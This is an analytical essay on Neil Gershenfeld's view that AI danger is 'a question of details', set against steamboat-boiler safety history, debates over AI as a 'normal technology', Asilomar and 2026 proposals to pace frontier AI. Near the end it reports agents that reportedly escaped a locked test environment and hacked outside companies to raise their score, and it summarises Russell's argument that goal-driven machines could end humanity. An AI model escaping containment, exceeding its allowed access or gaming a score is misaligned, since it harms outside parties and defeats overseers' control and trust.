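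Chalmers, who was also there, asked why Intel hadn't noticed years ago if the design was so stupid. Gershenfeld replied that the industry had been able to ignore the problem because chips kept steadily improving, and that companies had invested billions in the existing design.

Turing used his machine to prove that there are problems no computer can solve, as Gershenfeld acknowledges, and never intended it as a blueprint. Gershenfeld's criticism is also about efficiency. A computer with a separate memory can calculate the same things as one without, although it may need more time and energy. The separation of head and tape is therefore no reason to think that AI on ordinary chips must lack intelligence.

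Late in life, Turing studied morphogenesis, the process by which genes give rise to physical form. Gershenfeld's favourite example is the hand. The genome stores a series of steps that produce five fingers, such as growing along a chemical gradient or breaking a symmetry, without storing the number five anywhere. This is compact enough that, by his figures, a billion letters of DNA can specify a trillion cells.

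Gershenfeld thinks storing developmental steps in the genome also makes evolution more effective. Most random changes to a genome are fatal or have no effect, but a change to the developmental steps can turn webs into fingers or legs into wings. He sees the same principle in machine learning, where a good representation makes searching through small changes productive.

Gershenfeld calls the biological process "molecular intelligence" and complains that "brain centrism" overlooks it. The parallel with machine learning is helpful, but his conclusion depends on a broad meaning of "intelligence". Someone can accept everything he says about genes and still reserve the word for organisms that pursue goals. The parallel also weakens his claim that AI has no secret, because good representation seems to be a general principle behind both evolution and machine learning.

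### Counting the parts

In his 2019 summit talk, Gershenfeld joked that AI has a "mind body problem" because it has no body. He compared people with machines, first at thinking and then at building.

Gershenfeld estimates the computation involved in thinking by multiplying the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by about 100 signals a second. This gives 10¹⁷ operations a second, which a large supercomputer can match. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because nobody knows how much arithmetic a computer needs to do the work of one synaptic signal.

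Gershenfeld compares how fast a chip factory and the human body build things. He says a billion-dollar chip factory makes about 10¹⁷ transistors a month, which works out to about 4 × 10¹⁰ a second. He bases his figure for the body on ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. If each of a trillion cells has a million ribosomes, and each ribosome adds one amino acid a second, the body places 10¹⁸ amino acids a second.

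That is about 26 million times the factory's rate, or between seven and eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). On the podcast he rounded the factory's rate down to 10¹⁰ and got eight. In the summit talk he put the body's rate at only 10¹⁷. The higher figure is more plausible, because an adult makes roughly 300 grams of protein a day, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ amino acids a second.

A transistor, however, is a working switch on its own, while an amino acid usually has to join several hundred others to form a working protein. At 400 amino acids per protein, Gershenfeld's 10¹⁸ parts make 2.5 × 10¹⁵ proteins a second, which shrinks the gap with the factory to about five orders of magnitude. Many of those proteins also only replace old ones, while the factory's output is all new.

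His better point is that the body reached such a rate because ribosomes, though slow, help to make more ribosomes, while a chip factory doesn't make more chip factories. This difference is important in manufacturing, but it doesn't show that AI needs a body to think.

### Bodies for thinking and bodies that build themselves

In another reply to the 2015 Edge question, *Manipulators and Manipulanda*, the roboticist Josh Bongard (2015) does argue that machines need bodies to think, because they must act in order to think and need bodies in order to act. He asks readers to turn an object upside down with their eyes closed, and then to think about how they would manipulate a person. He suggests that people learn the social skill by building on the physical one. On this view, a robot with thousands of fingers would think differently from a human.

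Bongard treats the body as something a mind uses to learn. Gershenfeld uses "embodied AI" to mean a system that can construct itself, grow and evolve, so a robot with a processor in it would not qualify.

Language models are a problem for Bongard's argument because they can plan and reason without a body. He could reply that they learned from text by people who have bodies. But programs can also act by writing and running software, so action doesn't always require a body. The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised a related puzzle after Gershenfeld's *Morphogenesis* talk. She said that much of human intelligence passes through speech and writing, which are trivial compared with the complexity of the brain.

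Gershenfeld's laboratory is working on self-constructing machines. It aims to build an assembler that can copy itself from about twenty kinds of basic part, an idea he takes from the amino acids. He first tried to build directly from tiny parts up to large structures, which he later called a bad idea. The laboratory now develops robots at several sizes in parallel. In 2023 he described a paper in which two of his students showed that an assembly robot could be made of the same parts it assembles, so that robots could build more robots.

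One of those students, Miana Smith, now works on robots that construct buildings. *Building blocks for a greener skyline* (Campbell, 2026) describes her lattice blocks, which snap together like Lego. Her robots can be off by about 10 millimetres when placing a block, roughly a hundred times the tolerance of most industrial robots, because the blocks correct the error. Each robot costs a few hundred dollars instead of tens of thousands, so a builder could use many at once.

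Smith's blocks use the error correction that Gershenfeld wants from digital fabrication. But robots that assemble ready-made blocks are still far from a machine that can make all its own parts, including its processors. In 2019 Gershenfeld expected self-reproducing assemblers to emerge within the next fifty years.

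## Danger as a question of details

Gershenfeld expected the danger of AI to depend on details, as he thought it had with steam trains, gunpowder, nuclear power and biotechnology. He wrote that anyone who expected AI to be different was ignoring history.

Gershenfeld's claim that danger is a question of details could mean that making AI safe requires knowing how it goes wrong, which almost nobody disputes. It could also be a prediction that people will manage the dangers of AI by working out the details, because that is how they managed the dangers of four earlier technologies. The prediction holds only if those technologies turned out as he says and AI is similar enough to them to be predicted from their history.

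Gershenfeld doesn't describe what happened with any of the four technologies. Nuclear power certainly drew both kinds of forecast. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity "too cheap to meter", while many others feared nuclear war. Gunpowder is a poor example of salvation, because no improvement in its details stopped armies from killing people with it. The history of steam is among the best documented.

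### How steam boilers became safer

Gershenfeld mentions trains, but federal safety regulation in the United States began with steamboats. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, quotes an old account of Robert Fulton's steamboat on the Hudson in 1807, in which some sailors took it for a monster and lay flat on their decks in terror. The real danger was the boiler, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848.

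Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. Engineers, some of whom had served apprenticeships of only three months, knew that explosions were associated with low water but didn't know why.

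In 1824, after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour, a bill in Congress called for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but it did not pass. In 1838 some lawmakers wanted to ban high-pressure engines until somebody understood the problem. A ban would have left much of the danger in place, because low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones up to 1832.

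Research took longer to help than it should have. After a disaster in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and its team blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. But the separate edition of the report had only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, a government report with a print run of 10,000 reprinted long extracts.

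Congress passed its first safety law in July 1838, less than three months after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed more than 130 people near Cincinnati. The law required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no standard to apply. An inspector's only income from the work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. The law also made negligent crew members liable for manslaughter, but The Waterways Journal counts only 18 prosecutions and nine convictions in ten years.

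The law that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was far more specific. Once a year, inspectors had to test the boilers of every passenger steamer by filling them with water and raising the pressure. They tested high-pressure boilers at one and a half times the working limit, which was 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler. A boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without much of a blast, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. The boat also needed a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. A boat that did not comply could not get its papers.

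Langlois and colleagues estimated the yearly risk on the western rivers, counting both passengers and crew. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1834–38 | 23 | 250 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had already fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 law took effect. Owners had adopted some improvements voluntarily, including a separate "doctor" pump that kept the boiler full at the dock. The rate halved around 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the first law beyond the existing trend. The second law seems to have worked, since there were about 60% fewer explosions per mile between 1853 and 1860 than expected from the earlier pattern, although something else may have changed at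 the same time. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than regulation did, but they cannot statistically separate its effect from the general trend.

East-coast owners tended to oppose the 1852 law, while western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, which it now did. Steamboat owners and other businessmen also pushed for engineers to be licensed, possibly because a careful owner could otherwise lose business to a rival who hired cheap, unqualified staff.

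The law didn't cover freight boats and tugs until 1871, and it didn't prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis. It could legally carry 376 passengers but had more than 2,400 people aboard. Some estimates put the deaths at 1,800.

On land, compulsory standards came later still. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules soon afterwards, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first national code, 114 pages long, in 1915. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some boiler makers opposed the limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. Today 49 states have written parts of the code into law.

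The history of steam power therefore supports Gershenfeld on the main point, since pumps, tests and valves did more good than a ban would have. But 45 years passed between Fulton's steamboat and an effective law. Society could survive learning this slowly because each explosion killed a limited number of people and left others to investigate.

### Whether AI belongs with steam

Learning from accidents works only if people survive them. A record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Whether nuclear weapons had a 1% or a 50% chance of wiping out humanity by 2015, anyone alive that year would find that humanity had survived, so they couldn't tell from survival alone which chance was the true one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this kind of bias in a 2010 paper, *Anthropic Shadow*.

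Gershenfeld could correctly reply that the bias affects only disasters that leave nobody to observe them, whereas boiler explosions and near misses leave witnesses. But steam and gunpowder could never have killed everyone, so their history is weak evidence of whether people can manage a technology that might. The nuclear near misses are not reassuring either. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

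A second difference is that AI systems pursue goals and steam engines don't. In his own answer to the 2015 Edge question, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI researchers build machines that are good at achieving whatever goal somebody gives them, and that a more capable machine with a badly chosen goal does more damage. In the standard example, a machine built only to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Russell thought such machines could end the human species if they became more capable than people.

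Russell also warned against complacency with an example from the history of technology. The physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Another contributor, Hillis (2015), suggested in *I Think, Therefore AI* that machines with goals have precedents in corporations and governments. People designed these organisations to serve them, but the organisations developed goals of their own. They serve people imperfectly, yet still feed billions. Organisations are a better comparison for Gershenfeld's argument than gunpowder, because societies restrain them with details such as audits, courts and elections. Hillis expected thinking machines to be like organisations "only more so", but organisations depend on human staff who can refuse an order or report a crime.

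Inspectors locked the steamboat valve because engineers sometimes tampered with it to go faster in a race, but a safety measure for AI may have to withstand the AI itself as well as its operators. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score.

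In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people tend to reduce any complex new idea to "a familiar cliché". Gershenfeld's list, which runs from steam trains to biotechnology, is open to that complaint, though Bostrom wasn't replying to him. Like Gershenfeld, Bostrom didn't give a yes-or-no verdict. He thought superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, depending mainly on how hard it was to control. He allowed that there might be an easy solution and asked for more research.

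Russell was more specific, proposing that machines should learn what people value by watching what people do, and consult them before taking any serious action. He gave five reasons for optimism, including the huge written record of human behaviour and the commercial need for household robots that behave well. Two of the best-known people worried about AI were already trying to supply the details Gershenfeld was asking for.

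In his answer, also posted on his blog Rough Type (2015), the writer Nicholas Carr didn't expect machines to overtake people but worried about mindless software acting on its own. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a program with a hidden bug. It made more than four million deals in 45 minutes, including $7 billion of mistaken trades, and nearly bankrupted the firm. Carr compared this to the nineteenth century, when industry grew beyond people's ability to monitor it and trains crashed. Automated data processing eventually restored control, but Carr worried that data processing itself now needed controlling.

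This is close to Gershenfeld's view, since Carr's dangers are specific and engineers can work on them. It also shows that someone can reject the idea of superintelligence without finding the history comforting.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest recent case for a view like Gershenfeld's is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their argument depends on the distinction between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think these will give people time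 to find and fix faults.

That supplies a mechanism missing from Gershenfeld's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a goal-driven disaster unlikely, because a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because they think restriction would create single points of failure.

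The writer Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI was already spreading fast, because doctors, lawyers and programmers could start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. The *AI 2027* scenario also avoids the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, because an AI company can use its own systems for AI research well before hospitals or factories adopt them.

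The two camps later agreed in a joint article that AI would remain a normal technology while it stayed well short of general human ability, but that a system would not be normal if it arrived soon and matched people at nearly everything. The reference class therefore depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly. The small economic effects up to late 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption, but AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the possibility of such a system more important.

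### Pauses, and Gershenfeld's own fears

Researchers in biotechnology, the last item on Gershenfeld's list, once made a famous decision to stop some of their work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that some experiments should not go ahead.

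Gershenfeld could fairly call the pause a detail, since nobody at Asilomar was judging biotechnology as a whole. But if a pause counts as a detail, his objection applies only to people who would ban AI altogether or who see no need for precautions, not to those who want to stop some kinds of AI work for a time.

Gershenfeld brought up Asilomar himself on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, when the conversation turned to misuse of his own field. Fridman had asked about robots that reproduce, and Gershenfeld said he was not worried about runaway self-reproducing machines, popularly feared as "grey goo", because they would have to compete for water and sunlight with living things, which already use every technique his laboratory is developing. This is a good reason to think grey goo would be hard to make, but it is not proof that it would lose, since invasive species often beat native ones that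 have had far longer to adapt to a place.

He was also fairly relaxed about people making guns in fab labs, because guns are easy to get elsewhere. He said the labs had given people in war zones an alternative to making weapons.

Biotechnology did frighten Gershenfeld. He thought that as the tools spread, somebody could learn to make a serious biological threat. He didn't expect central control to prevent it. Colour copiers once printed hidden codes that identified the machine, he said, but the authorities eventually couldn't keep up. He said the Asilomar system of supervised research works only "if you can identify who's doing it and where". He wanted to encourage people to work in the open by offering them help, company and equipment they wouldn't have in a basement.

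He acknowledged that this might sound naive and said his view came from years of watching communities use the labs. That experience is much less relevant to one determined person who prefers to work in the basement than to ordinary users, and with a dangerous enough technology, one person may be enough to cause serious harm.

The approach fits his 2015 answer well. He considered three dangers separately, asked how each would work, and came to different conclusions. His test for when supervision works is also useful for AI, though it gives a different result there than for biology. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars and enormous data centres, so a government can find out who is doing it and where. It can't find out who is using a model, or where, once a company has released it for anyone to download.

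### Who joined the debate, and what they asked for

Gershenfeld (2015) says that people making many of the most important contributions to AI were absent from both sides of the debate. This is hard to accept, because the Edge contributors included Russell, the leaders of Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers. Norvig, who contributed *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015), was a research director at Google and had written the standard AI textbook with Russell. Both Russell and Gershenfeld had also commented on Lanier's 2014 feature.

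That same January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI. An attached paper gave the kind of detail Gershenfeld wanted, listing research problems such as how to verify that a system meets its specification and how to keep control of it once it is running.

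Gershenfeld probably wrote his answer before the letter came out. By "contributors" he seems to have meant the people who developed compressed sensing, convex relaxation and kernel methods, few of whom were prominent in the debate. One exception on the Edge list is Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who did early work on the mathematics that kernel methods use.

By 2026 the claim was out of date. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement whose signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

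The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate halt. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) says that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Steamboat owners may have wanted compulsory licences for engineers for a similar reason.

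In November, Anthropic's chief executive described possible rules of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on people's choices and is not fixed, so people must ask how to build AI as well as whether to. This is close to Gershenfeld's view. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and he proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

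Most of this is detail in Gershenfeld's sense, including the parts that involve stopping. The 1852 law worked in a similar way, because an inspector could refuse a certificate to one boat, for a stated reason, until the owner fixed the problem. But the inspector could compare the reading on a pressure gauge with a set limit. Nobody yet has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system will stay under control, so a decision to block training would depend much more on judgment.

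Who writes the rules also matters. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups had told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and had called for compulsory independent audits. The 1838 steamboat law shows why audits should be independent, since its inspectors depended on fees from the owners they inspected. But governments don't have to work out every detail themselves. Engineers wrote the boiler code, and the states made it compulsory.
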